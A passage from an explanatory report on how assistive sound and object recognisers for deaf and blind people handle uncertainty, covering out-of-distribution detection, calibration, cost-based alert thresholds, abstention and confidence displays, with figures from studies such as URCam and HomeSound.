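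Neither method helps if the unfamiliar input gets raw scores as high as a familiar one. The reversing lorry had raw scores of 2.5, 1 and 0, which give an energy of −2.77. If real smoke alarms usually have energies near −12, then −2.77 clearly suggests an unfamiliar sound. If they are usually near −3, the lorry looks like a typical smoke alarm. The developer has to run the classifier on real examples to find out which is the case.

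Density methods look at where an input lies among the training examples. The best known uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts how many standard deviations an input is from the centre of a class, allowing for the fact that the class may be spread out more in some directions than in others. For a class with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records the spread, the squared distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

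A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input to its k-th closest training example. Computing it requires no assumption about the shape of the class.

The four doorbell recordings show how these methods differ. Their horizontal standard deviation is 3.16. They have no vertical spread, which would make the Mahalanobis distance impossible to compute, so this example assumes that more recordings had shown a vertical standard deviation of 0.5. In every column below except the level, a higher number means a less familiar input.

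| New sound | VSom's index (level) | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5.2, 0) | 1.2 (2) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| (0, 1.9) | −0.1 (5) | 3.8 | 2.76 |
| (0, 0) | −2 (5) | 0 | 2 |

The Mahalanobis distance correctly picks out the sound at (0, 1.9), because doorbells hardly vary in that direction. But it gives a perfect score to the empty centre, because it assumes that a class is densest in the middle. Only the distance to the nearest recording marks both of these sounds as less familiar than the one at (5.2, 0). Its weakness is that a single mislabelled recording creates a small region where any sound gets a familiar score. This matters for systems that users train themselves, since about 10% of the samples that Jain and colleagues' participants recorded contained errors, most often because the labelled sound was absent or another sound was also present.

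### How well current methods work

Studies of these methods usually report two figures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than tossing a coin. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the system accepts when researchers set its threshold to accept 95% of familiar ones. FPR95 is more informative for a user because every unfamiliar input the system accepts gets a wrong label.

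*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports how often a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in a thousand classes, accepted unfamiliar images. These images came from four other collections: one of plants and animals, one of textures and two of scenes. On average, the classifier accepted 60% of them with softmax, 57% with energy and 53% with the maximum logit. An app for blind people that performed like this would give a confident name to more than half of the photos it should decline.

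The averages also combine very different results. On the plants and animals, softmax did far better than energy, accepting 41% of the unfamiliar images while energy accepted 65%. On one of the scene collections, energy did better, accepting 46% while softmax accepted 68%. The 2020 paper that introduced the energy score reported a similar reversal for the Mahalanobis distance, which did far better than softmax and energy on some collections of unfamiliar images, with an FPR95 as low as 13%. On photos of places, however, its FPR95 was 69%, compared with 40% for energy.

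The choice of network can matter even more than the choice of score. *Open Horizons* tested four scores on three networks, which the researchers used without further training. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny are image classifiers, while CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions. The figures are AUROC:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60% | 66% | 84% |
| Energy | 65% | 71% | 87% |
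| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 49% | 88% |
| Nearest neighbours | 53% | 51% | 88% |

Both distance methods performed close to chance with ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, but slightly better than the other methods with CLIP. A distance score is useful only if the network places similar inputs close together, so a developer who takes one from a published study and uses it with a different network may get a worthless score.

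*Open Horizons* also reports how many familiar photos a strict threshold rejects. At a threshold that rejected 95% of the unknown photos, softmax on ResNet-50 also rejected 87% of the familiar ones. The best combination, energy on CLIP, rejected 38%, so an app with that setting would refuse to name more than a third of the familiar products.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) reports results in the same range. It tested a model that learned bird classes in batches, much as a user might add sounds to a phone. With a standard classifier and five batches, AUROC was 79% for softmax, 84% for both energy and the maximum logit, and 82% for entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. With twenty batches, AUROC fell to 73% for energy but was 80% for softmax. A score that works well when an app is new may therefore need retesting after the user adds classes.

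Many other methods are now available. *TriScore* (2026) compares its own method with 15 others that a developer can add to a trained classifier without retraining it. Such methods would suit an existing assistive app, but none is a safe default. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that many such methods performed very differently in large tests on medical and industrial data than in the settings where researchers developed them.

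The best direct comparison for sound is *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), which tested a classifier of human vocal sounds, such as laughs and coughs, on seven collections of other audio. Average FPR95 was 64% with softmax and 44% with the nearest-neighbour distance. On a collection of everyday environmental sounds, the figures were 58% and 49%, so even the nearest-neighbour distance accepted about half of the recordings as human vocal sounds.

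The type of unfamiliar input explains much of this variation. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) distinguishes near inputs, which are new classes that resemble the known ones, from far inputs, such as handwritten digits given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that methods of this kind often stop improving on near inputs, because the known and unknown classes overlap in the network's features. Many inputs that matter in assistive use are near ones, such as a new appliance's beep or a different flavour of the same brand of soup, and good results on far inputs are weak evidence that a method will detect them.

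### Giving the unknown a class of its own

Some newer systems try to represent unknown sounds explicitly. *Few-Shot Open-Set Audio Classification Using Attention Information-Fused Prototypes* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends the kind of prototype network that ProtoSound uses. The model learns known sounds from a few samples each and generates one additional prototype for everything unknown, so it can compare a new sound with "unknown" just as it does with "doorbell". On three public datasets, none of them from deaf people's homes, it outperformed earlier methods, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

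Models that link audio with language can still be limited to a fixed list of answers, even though a developer can add a class by describing it in words instead of collecting recordings. *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (2026) tested several of these models on household sounds, with 23 possible answers. One of them, CLAP, compares the recording with a phrase for each candidate, such as "a wireless doorbell chime", and finds the most similar. One candidate always ranks highest, even if the true source isn't on the list.

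*Towards Open World Sound Event Detection* (Pham, Le and Le, 2026) describes a system that also learns from unknown sounds. It marks when an unknown sound starts and stops, a person labels some of these sounds, and the system learns them as new classes. Over time, the lorry's beep could become a known class instead of a recurring false smoke alarm. But labelling is difficult for a deaf user, an objection Jain and colleagues make to an earlier system, ListenLearner, which asks its user "what sound was that?" A hearing person can usually answer, but a deaf person may be able to only if the source is in view, like a running tap, and will otherwise need help from someone who heard the sound.

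## Deciding when the system should answer, warn or say it does not know

A recogniser needs rules for choosing a response based on its confidence score. It can name the sound or object, send an alert, report that it could not identify the input, or stay silent. Most rules compare a probability with a threshold, so a misleading probability can lead to the wrong response even when the threshold is sensible.

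### How a calibrated 90% can mean 63%

Suppose developers test a sound recogniser on thousands of recordings from its known classes, and 90% of the labels it gives at a score of 90% are right. Its scores are well calibrated at that level. A deaf person then uses it at home, where only 70% of the sounds that score 90% belong to a known class. The others come from drills, lorries and new appliances. The label for each of these must be wrong, because the right one is not on the list. At that score, the chance that a label is right is therefore

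P(right) = P(known) × P(right if known) = 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

Of 100 labels shown with 90% confidence, 63 are right, 7 give one known sound the name of another, and 30 are for sounds the recogniser could not have named.

The 70% refers only to sounds in the home that score 90%. If the recogniser gave nearly all unfamiliar sounds low scores, a score of 90% would be roughly accurate however noisy the street was. But classifiers often give high scores to sounds they were never trained on, as Wang and Yu's animal recogniser did with phone alerts.

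The share of known sounds also differs between users. In a quiet flat where it is 95%, a sound label displayed with 90% confidence has about an 86% chance of being correct. Beside a building site where the share is 30%, the chance is 27%. Developers therefore can't correct for this with a single figure set at the factory.

### What calibration methods can and cannot repair

Calibration methods adjust a classifier's scores after training. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduces them with a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40–49% chance of rain, so those forecasts were slightly too low. A calibration method similarly compares a classifier's scores with how often its answers were right, using examples held back from training. It then fits a curve that converts each score into the share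 of answers with that score that were right.

The methods differ mainly in the shape of the curve. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, which works well when scores sit too close to the middle. Beta calibration uses three adjustable numbers and can also correct scores that are too extreme. Isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps, so it can follow almost any pattern in which higher scores mean more correct answers.

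Temperature scaling, a common method for neural networks, divides every raw score by the same number, T, before the softmax step. When a watch reported a reversing lorry as a smoke alarm, the raw scores were 2.5, 1 and 0, which gave "smoke alarm" a share of 77%. With T = 2, the scores become 1.25, 0.5 and 0, and the share falls to 57%. The top label stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

But the confidence for a real smoke alarm with the same raw scores would also fall to 57%. A method that only converts scores into other scores has to treat two inputs with the same scores alike, even if one is familiar and the other is not. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024) points out that confidence for an input from an unknown class should ideally be as low as possible, since every available label is wrong. With three known classes, however,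 the largest softmax share can never drop below 33%, whatever the value of T.

Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, measured how much this matters. They trained an image classifier on six of the ten classes in a standard collection of small photos and tested it on all ten. They chose T using held-back training photos, which included no unknown classes. For comparison, they also ran the usual test, in which all ten classes are known. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight.

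| Test | Error before temperature scaling | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| All classes known | 6.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Six known, four unknown | 34.6 points | 23.0 points |
| Six known, four unknown, with OpenMax | 33.5 points | 19.7 points |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the error when every class was known. When the test included unknown classes, an average gap of 23 percentage points remained, and adding OpenMax, which reserves some probability for "unknown", helped only a little. The test's mix of four unknown classes in ten was arbitrary, so the gap in a real home could be smaller or larger.

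Confidence can also be unreliable when the system knows the object but the photo is poor. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), temperature scaling on clear satellite images barely changed one classifier's calibration error on cloudy ones, which was 40.0 points before and 40.3 after. Dim kitchen light may affect product photos in a similar way, so a developer who calibrates an app on sharp photos has no reason to expect its percentages to be accurate in those conditions.

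One remedy is to include unfamiliar sounds in the calibration data. The fitted curve would lower the 90% confidence score to 63%, but that figure would be accurate only for homes with the same mix of sounds. It is better to estimate the chance that each input is known, for instance from its distance to stored examples, and multiply the confidence score by that chance. This estimate also needs calibrating, with unfamiliar sounds from homes like the user's, and few developers have such recordings. Silva Filho and colleagues explicitly leave unfamiliar inputs out of their survey, so a developer who follows the standard methods correctly can still get the misleading 90%.

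### Setting an alert threshold from the costs of errors

Suppose a developer does have a trustworthy probability, *p*, that a particular sound has occurred. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Sending an alert costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, because the alert is false with probability 1 − *p*. Staying silent costs *p* × *M*. The system should send an alert when the alert costs less:

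(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same rule and credits it to Elkan. If missing a smoke alarm is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, then *F* = 1, *M* = 50 and the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the watch should vibrate even if the sound is probably something else. If missing birdsong is half as bad as a false alarm, then *F* = 1, *M* = 0.5 and the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. HomeSound's 50% cut-off for every sound would be right only if a false alarm and a miss were always equally bad.

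With calibrated scores, a designer can change these thresholds without retraining the classifier. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls this property immensely useful. It helps when the consequences of errors change or when some classes become more or less common. A parent could lower the threshold for detecting a crying baby at night, when missing a cry is worse, and raise it when someone else is looking after the child.

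Real smoke alarms are rare, but training sets often contain similar numbers of each sound, so a recogniser's score can greatly overstate the chance that a sound is a smoke alarm. Suppose developers trained a recogniser on equal numbers of smoke alarms and other sounds, but only one sound in 1,000 in the home is a smoke alarm. The real odds of a smoke alarm are then 999 times lower than the score implies, so a score of about 95% corresponds to a real chance of 2%. If a designer applied the 0.02 threshold to the uncorrected score, the watch would vibrate at a real chance as low as about 1 in 50,000.

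### When too many alerts make users ignore them

Even if the probability is correct, alerts right at a threshold of 0.02 are false 49 times out of 50. The formula counts each false alarm as a separate nuisance, but a person who has got up for 49 false alarms may ignore the next alert. If that one is real, the alert will not have prevented the miss.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of industrial alarms usually set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Most of the resulting alarms are false, so operators come to trust the system less and respond more slowly or less often. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect.

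It is unclear how much false alarms reduce people's responses to warnings. According to *Socio-meteorology* (2021), researchers still dispute whether this effect exists for weather warnings, and in one experiment false alarms had so little effect that there was no good evidence for reducing them. In an experiment described in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching road scenes ignored warning sounds whether the warnings were fairly reliable or not. Some earlier simulator studies had found that drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, while others had found little difference. None of this work involved deaf people at home, who may have no other way to learn of a fire and so may keep responding for longer.

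A designer can account for this loss of trust by adding it to *F*, the harm of a false alarm. Suppose each false alarm makes the user 5 percentage points less likely to respond to the next real smoke alarm, and missing a real alarm has a harm of 50. The added expected harm is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so *F* rises from 1 to 3.5 and the threshold from about 0.02 to 0.07. The 5 points are invented, but they show that a modest loss of trust can more than triple the threshold.

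Alerts for one class may also make users less responsive to alerts for another. Birdsong alerts at 10% would do little harm individually, but they would arrive on the same wrist, with the same vibration, as the smoke alarm. A user who learns to ignore vibrations in general may miss the smoke alarm too. This is a reason to be stricter with birdsong than the harm from birdsong alerts alone would justify.

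### Entropy and the rule behind "Don't know"

The penalty for declining to answer sets a threshold in the same way. Suppose a wrong label has a penalty of 1 and a "Don't know" has a penalty of *c*, between 0 and 1. The best policy is to decline whenever the most likely label has a probability of 1 − *c* or less (*When in Doubt, Summon the Titans*, 2021). For someone with a peach allergy, a wrong label might be 20 times as bad as having to take another photo. Then *c* is 0.05, and the app should name the can's contents only when the most likely label has a probability above 95%.

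Hong and Kacorri's test app, URCam, used a much lower confidence threshold of 0.4. The cost rule would justify this threshold if a "Don't know" were 60% as bad as a wrong label. The researchers do not explain why they chose 0.4. MYCam, an earlier app trained by its blind users, also said "Don't know" when it was uncertain. *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (Hong, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) explains that the aim was to limit errors that users could not check without sight.

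URCam also said "Don't know" if the entropy of its scores was above 2.0. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels. If the labels have shares p₁ to p_K, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

If one label has 100% of the probability, the entropy is 0. If 15 labels share the probability equally, the entropy is ln 15, or about 2.71.

Hong and Kacorri do not say which logarithm they used to calculate entropy. Suppose the top label has a share *p* and the other 14 labels split the rest evenly. With natural logarithms, the entropy at *p* = 0.4 is 2.26, so the app declines to answer even though the label has passed the confidence test. The app speaks the label only when *p* reaches about 0.505, where the entropy falls to 2.0. With base-2 logarithms, *p* would have to reach about 0.70.

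The rule is much more lenient when only two labels compete. If the app gives Coca-Cola 52% and Diet Coke 48%, the entropy is only 0.69 and the top score is above 0.4, so the app announces "Coca-Cola" even though the two scores are nearly equal. Cans that the classifier confuses often feel alike too, so a blind person is least able to catch this kind of error by touch. The app would decline to answer here if the rule also required a clear lead over the second label.

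### What happened when blind people used URCam

The 12 participants were between 32 and 70 years old. Three were totally blind, five had some light perception and four were legally blind. The researchers had trained the app on 225 photos of each of 15 grocery products, all taken by blind people in an earlier study. They delivered the products, a phone and smart glasses to participants' homes, and watched through the glasses' camera over a video call.

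Each participant went through the products twice. When the app answered "Don't know", they took more photos until it gave a label, which they then judged.

The app said "Don't know" 216 times in all. This happened in about 8 of each person's 30 trials on average, and often more than once in a row. The researchers coded what people did next:

| Response to "Don't know" | Cases |
|---|---|
| Rotated the product to show another side | 119 |
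| Moved the camera to show another side | 29 |
| Moved the product somewhere else | 23 |
| Held the product differently | 17 |
| Changed the distance to the camera | 11 |
| Changed nothing | 10 |
| Other changes | 7 |

None of the participants had expertise in machine learning, and the app gave no hint about what was wrong with the photo. Even so, they tried something different in all but 10 cases. Rotating the product is a sensible choice, because the brand and flavour are often on only one side of a packet. "Don't know" was therefore a useful sign that the photo was not good enough, but participants had to find out by trial and error whether to turn the product, move it or step back.

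The labels the app eventually gave were right 76% of the time, and participants caught about half of the errors. On average, each person accepted 3.7 wrong labels but rejected only 0.8 right ones, so overreliance was far more common than underreliance. Participants were certain or very certain in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong label, but in only 40% of those where they rejected a right one.

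Eight of the twelve participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify. This may be partly because people don't count the errors they never notice. One participant noticed a mistake only when the app called a second LaCroix can apricot too, since one of the two had to be mango. In a real kitchen, there may be no second can to reveal the mistake.

Practice made people faster at judging labels but no better at catching errors. The average time to judge a label fell from 6.8 seconds in the first round to 4.2 in the second. People caught 51% of errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were also certain less often in the second round, partly because the app sometimes gave a different label for the same product.

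Every participant used the version of the app that could reply "Don't know", so the study can't show whether that reply helped, or how many of the 216 photos the app would have labelled correctly if it had guessed. The "Don't know" replies may also have increased people's trust in the labels they did hear. A person who has heard that reply several times could reasonably assume that the app names something only when its confidence is high. That assumption might explain some of the 84%, but so might a general tendency to trust the app.

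The study also did not test whether the app would abstain on unfamiliar products. Hong and Kacorri included the entropy rule to separate products the app was trained on from those it was not, but the app had been trained on all 15 products in the study. Someone who photographs an unfamiliar product might hear a confident but wrong name, or might keep hearing "Don't know" however they turn it. Participants also had to continue until they got a label, whereas a person at home can give up or ask someone.

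### Telling people that the system has declined

Researchers have run the missing comparison in other settings. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to decide whether photos from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI model had been uncertain enough about all 80 photos to defer to a person, and the researchers chose the photos so that the model's guesses were right half the time. Each photo came with no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's guess, or both the note and the guess.

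People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The researchers suggest that the message made people expect a hard photo and concentrate. Showing the model's guess lowered accuracy overall. When the guess was wrong and came without the message, accuracy fell to 41.9%, which is below chance. Wrong guesses lowered accuracy more than right guesses raised it because people already tended to agree with the model on the photos it got right, which left less room for improvement.

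This is evidence against the reply "Don't know, but possibly Coca-Cola". However, the participants were sighted and had only the photo. A blind person cannot study the photo more closely, but can pick up the can, shake it or photograph the other side. A guess might help them if it suggests something to check, just as a deaf person who sees an uncertain "microwave or clock alarm" knows where to look. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold across other tasks and kinds of user.

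A later experiment found that people can misread an abstention. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and each condition needed its own treatment. Clinicians first worked alone, then saw either all of an AI model's predictions or all except those likely to be wrong. They read "the model defers to you" in place of each hidden prediction.

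| On conditions where the model was likely to be wrong | Alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the doubtful predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition. Some may still have taken it that way, or the conditions the model named may have come to mind more easily. Compared with working alone, the rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points higher among those who had, though the two groups also differed in age and profession.

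A user could make the same mistake with a food label. If an app reports "contains wheat and milk" and adds that it could not read the rest, a hurried user may conclude that there are no nuts. "I could not check for nuts" is harder to misunderstand because it specifies what is still unknown. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so they hid every wrong prediction on these cases. A real system would still show some wrong answers because it has no true answers to check against.

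Declining to answer can also change how people treat a system's later answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser showed one group "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions and always gave the other group advice. The researchers counted how often people switched to the adviser's choice in the last two decisions, where both groups got advice.

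Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, 53% switched if the adviser had sometimes declined, compared with 38% if it never had. Among everyone else, the share fell from 73% to 68% when the adviser sometimes declined, which could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the task less tiring when the adviser sometimes declined. Blind people who are confident in their own checks might likewise be more willing to listen to an app that does not comment on everything. But the advice in the experiment was always sound. If an app is wrong a quarter of the time, being more willing to accept its labels could make users over-rely on it more.

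In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions that an AI assistant would get wrong. People with access to its answers almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as people without the AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. The experiment did not include an assistant that declined to answer, so it can't show that abstention would fix this. But it suggests that a wrong label is worse than no label, because a wrong label removes a doubt that might have led the user to check.

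### Blind users' questions that have no answer

Photo apps that answer in sentences also have to decide when to decline. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) describes a test of six vision-language models on 600 questions that blind people asked about their own photos. People who looked at the photos judged 230 questions unanswerable, often because the picture was blurred or the object was out of frame. Google's Gemini declined to answer 14% of these, and OpenAI's GPT-4V declined 82%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

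Instructing Gemini to decline unanswerable questions helped, raising the share it declined to 51%. But the share of its refusals that concerned answerable questions also rose, from 22% to 35%. Reducing wrong answers usually means more needless refusals, and the right balance again depends on how much harm each mistake could do. A needless refusal about the colour of a shirt does little harm, while an invented expiry date could make someone ill.

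Twenty blind and low-vision people rated answers about photos from Gemini, GPT-4V and human experts, and found all three highly plausible. The answers from GPT-4V and the experts often mentioned uncertainty caused by poor photos. This reduced participants' trust, so they trusted Gemini's short answers despite the lack of detail. Sighted people who saw the photos rated Gemini's answers as significantly less correct than the others. Users may therefore prefer a less accurate app that never expresses doubt to one that does, which would give companies a reason to hide uncertainty.

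The raters often took low-quality photos and found it repetitive to hear about blur every time, unless the blur explained why the model could not answer. A refusal is the right moment to mention blur, because the user can then take another photo. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people using Be My AI, when the app could not answer a question at first, participants sometimes resolved it by sending more photos.

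### Silence, "Don't know" or a vaguer label

A sound-recognition watch listens all the time, so if it shows nothing when it is uncertain, a deaf wearer does not know there was a sound. That is acceptable for birdsong but dangerous for a possible smoke alarm. A blind person who has taken a photo to identify a can is waiting for a reply, and silence would leave them wondering whether the app had crashed, so "Don't know" is clearly better than no answer.

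On a watch, the equivalent of "Don't know" is an alert such as "unknown sound". The wearer learns that something happened, but not whether to get up. A home also produces unfamiliar sounds all day, so an alert for each would soon be tiresome.

When a classifier is unsure, a more general label can be more useful than an unreliable specific one or no answer. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) describes a method that arranges labels in a tree, from specific to general, and moves up to a more general label when the classifier is unsure. Suppose a recogniser divides its confidence about a sound as follows: smoke alarm 35%, carbon monoxide alarm 30%, microwave 20%, kettle 10% and dog 5%. No single label reaches 60%, but the two alarms add up to 65%, and including the microwave, which also beeps, raises the total to 85%. The system would report "an alarm" with a threshold of 60% and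 "a beep" with a threshold of 80%.

Vaguer labels are also more likely to be correct for some unfamiliar sounds. The reversing lorry beeps, so "a beep" is correct even though lorries are not a known class. The label can therefore be right even when P(known) is zero. This works only if the sound resembles a known group, so reporting a drill as "a beep" would still be wrong.

How far up the tree the system goes should depend on the consequences of giving a less specific label. The wearer should respond the same way to a smoke alarm and a carbon monoxide alarm, so little is lost by labeling both "An alarm". "A beep" could mean an emergency or a finished microwave meal, so the wearer has to go and look. If the chance of a smoke alarm is 35%, far above the 0.02 threshold, the watch should mention it even when it shows the vaguer label. "A beep, possibly a smoke alarm" would be longer but safer.

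A general label helps blind users only if it adds to what they already know by touch. Someone holding a can learns nothing from "a can", but "a can of soup" tells them what is inside. Most people in Jain and colleagues' simulated home thought that a rough category such as "an alarm-like sound" could be useful, but no experiment described here has compared silence, "Don't know" and a vaguer label with deaf or blind users. One risk to test for is that people will fill in the missing detail themselves. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* cites earlier research in which blind people often filled in details to make sense of a description that didn't fit, instead of suspecting an error. Similarly, someone expecting the microwave to finish may assume that "a beep" means the microwave and not get up to check.

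## Showing confidence on screens and watches to people who are deaf or hard of hearing

A smartwatch has room for only a few words, and its wearer may glance at it for just a second while cooking or talking to a guest. A kitchen tablet has more room but is useful only when it is in view. Designers have tried percentages, levels, fainter icons, underlined text and different vibrations to show how much to trust a sound label. These formats differ in how quickly people can understand them and in how exact they make the score look.

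### What each format implies

"Doorbell, 77%" implies that the developers can tell a 77% chance from a 76% one, which takes a lot of data. Suppose labels with that score are right a share *p* of the time. To measure *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, developers need roughly this many test sounds with that score:

n = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / e²

When *p* = 0.77, *n* is about 6,800 for a margin of one percentage point and 68 for a margin of ten. A modest set of recordings can therefore support a few broad confidence levels, but not a hundred. Few wearers would miss the extra detail, because someone who sees "doorbell" a few times a week would take years to notice whether the label was right 77% or 70% of the time.

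Percentages from different recognisers are also hard to compare, and a person who changes apps has no way of knowing that "60%" means something different in the new one. *SPECTRA* (Goodman, McDonnell and colleagues, 2025) describes a recogniser that deaf and hard-of-hearing people train themselves. It listed a sound in its history only if the sound scored 70% or more. Earlier systems used thresholds of 50% and 60%, but the team chose a higher one because their recogniser had only six classes. The average score per class is 17% with six classes and 5% with twenty, so a score of 50% stands out less with six.

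Words such as "high" and "low" are quicker to read and imply less precision, but users don't know where one level ends and the next begins. VSom's 0-to-5 level looks like a star rating for accuracy, although it measures only fit.

| Format | What the user has to take in | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | A label and a number | Accuracy to one percentage point |
| Word or level | A label and one word or digit | A few broad groups |
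| "Maybe", with alternatives | Two or more labels | That one of the labels is right |
| Fainter icon | One picture, once the user knows the code | A rough scale, easily mistaken for loudness or distance |
| Underlined or italic text | The text itself | Usually just two levels, sure and unsure |
| Vibration pattern | Nothing on the screen | Two or three levels of something, perhaps urgency |

The middle column is a judgement based on how much there is to read, since none of the studies described here timed people reading these formats on a watch. "Maybe" implies that one of the listed sounds is correct, which is false for an unfamiliar sound. If a lorry reverses outside, all three guesses in "maybe smoke alarm, doorbell or kettle" are wrong.

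### HomeSound

Jain, Mack and colleagues, in *HomeSound* (2020), showed people confidence scores in their homes. Their first version had three to five tablets per home, which showed how loud each room was but did not name sounds. One participant pointed out that watching a tablet for the kettle's whistle was no better than watching the kettle. The tablets also showed past sounds as blocks, using width for duration, height for loudness and opacity for pitch. Matthews and colleagues had used opacity for confidence, so anyone who used both systems would have had to interpret it differently in each.

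The second version could name 19 sounds, and participants chose up to eight for each room. The tablets showed each label with its confidence on a floor plan and in the history. A watch vibrated and showed the label, the confidence and the room. The system ignored any sound that was quieter than 50 decibels or identified with less than 50% confidence. Six deaf or hard-of-hearing people and two hearing people from their households used the system for three weeks in four homes. Two of these homes had also tried the first version.

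The researchers report no reactions to the confidence scores. Participants talked about wrong labels and the watch vibrating too often. The system detected about 3,300 sounds a day in each home and named two-thirds of them. Over 16 waking hours, that is more than two named sounds a minute, too many for anyone to consider a percentage for each. Three participants used the snooze button, and two others got used to the vibrations. One took the watch off when guests came because snoozing one sound after another seemed rude. Five wanted the watch to alert them only once to a continuing sound such as speech.

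Inconsistent errors were the most troublesome. At first, the system recognised knocks at one family's front door, so the hearing children assumed it would always alert their deaf parents. Later, a visitor knocked repeatedly but the watch did not respond, and one of the children eventually came to ask why nobody was opening the door.

People can learn to allow for a consistent error. If a kitchen fan always appears as "microwave", they learn that the label means "microwave or fan". If the system recognises a knock on Monday but misses one on Tuesday, they have no pattern to learn. A confidence score would not have helped this family either, because a missed knock produces no label on the watch, so no score would appear.

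Participants found their own ways round some of the errors:

- When the system missed a knock, the dog barked, the watch reported "dog bark" and its owner went to look.
- One person ignored "microwave" in the bedroom because no microwave could be running there.
- Another saw "hazard alarm" but no flashing lights, and a hearing spouse confirmed that the sound came from outside.
- The person who ignored "microwave" also saw "hammering" in several rooms at once, realised that these three rooms were the ones closer to the street, and concluded that it was construction noise.

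In two of these cases, the useful clue was the room, which the watch showed with the label. None of the cases involved the confidence score. The children in one home also played sounds to the tablets to test the system. Hearing children can judge the results, so a game like this could give deaf parents a rough idea of which labels to trust.

Before the deployment, the researchers tested the recogniser on 1,200 recordings from five homes. It was right 86% of the time on average, but only 51% for alarm clocks and 45% for dishwashers, and it labelled 24% of phone rings as doorbells. The researchers have no accuracy figures from the deployment.

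### Vaguer labels for doubtful sounds

Jain and colleagues suggest that a future version could show less specific information at low confidence, such as "a sound occurred", instead of hiding the sound. This might have helped the family with the visitor. But the system left about 1,100 sounds a day unnamed in each home, too many for the watch to vibrate for each one. The tablet's history, which participants already used to look back over the day, is a better place for such a label.

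*A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Designing Sound Awareness Systems* (Huang, Wood and colleagues, 2024) proposes vaguer labels for all sounds. Its recogniser has 18 classes that describe what a sound is like, such as "beep", "thump" and "liquid flowing", and the user works out the source from the situation. The team interviewed eight sign language interpreters so that the classes would match the way American Sign Language describes sounds. For example, they merged "tap" with "knock" because the signs were similar.

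Nine deaf people tried the idea over video calls. For each class, they saw the label, a description of the sign and some examples. The researchers then named three settings and asked what the sound might be in each. One participant took "beep" to mean a car horn on a busy street but a ready order in a restaurant. The team's recogniser for these classes was right 98.6% of the time, but its training and test clips all came from an online library of sound effects.

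These results are promising, but the researchers could judge only whether a guess was plausible, because the imagined settings had no correct answers. Their "beep" class covers microwaves, car horns and fire alarms, so the label would count as right even if the user mistook a fire alarm for the microwave. Vaguer labels can make a recogniser more accurate by leaving the hardest part of the decision to the user.

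### SoundWatch

For *Not There Yet* (2023), researchers at the University of Michigan gave ten deaf and hard-of-hearing people watches running the SoundWatch app for three weeks. The app recognizes 20 kinds of sound and shows each sound's label, loudness and time. It shows a label only when its confidence is above 50%, and it does not show the confidence score.

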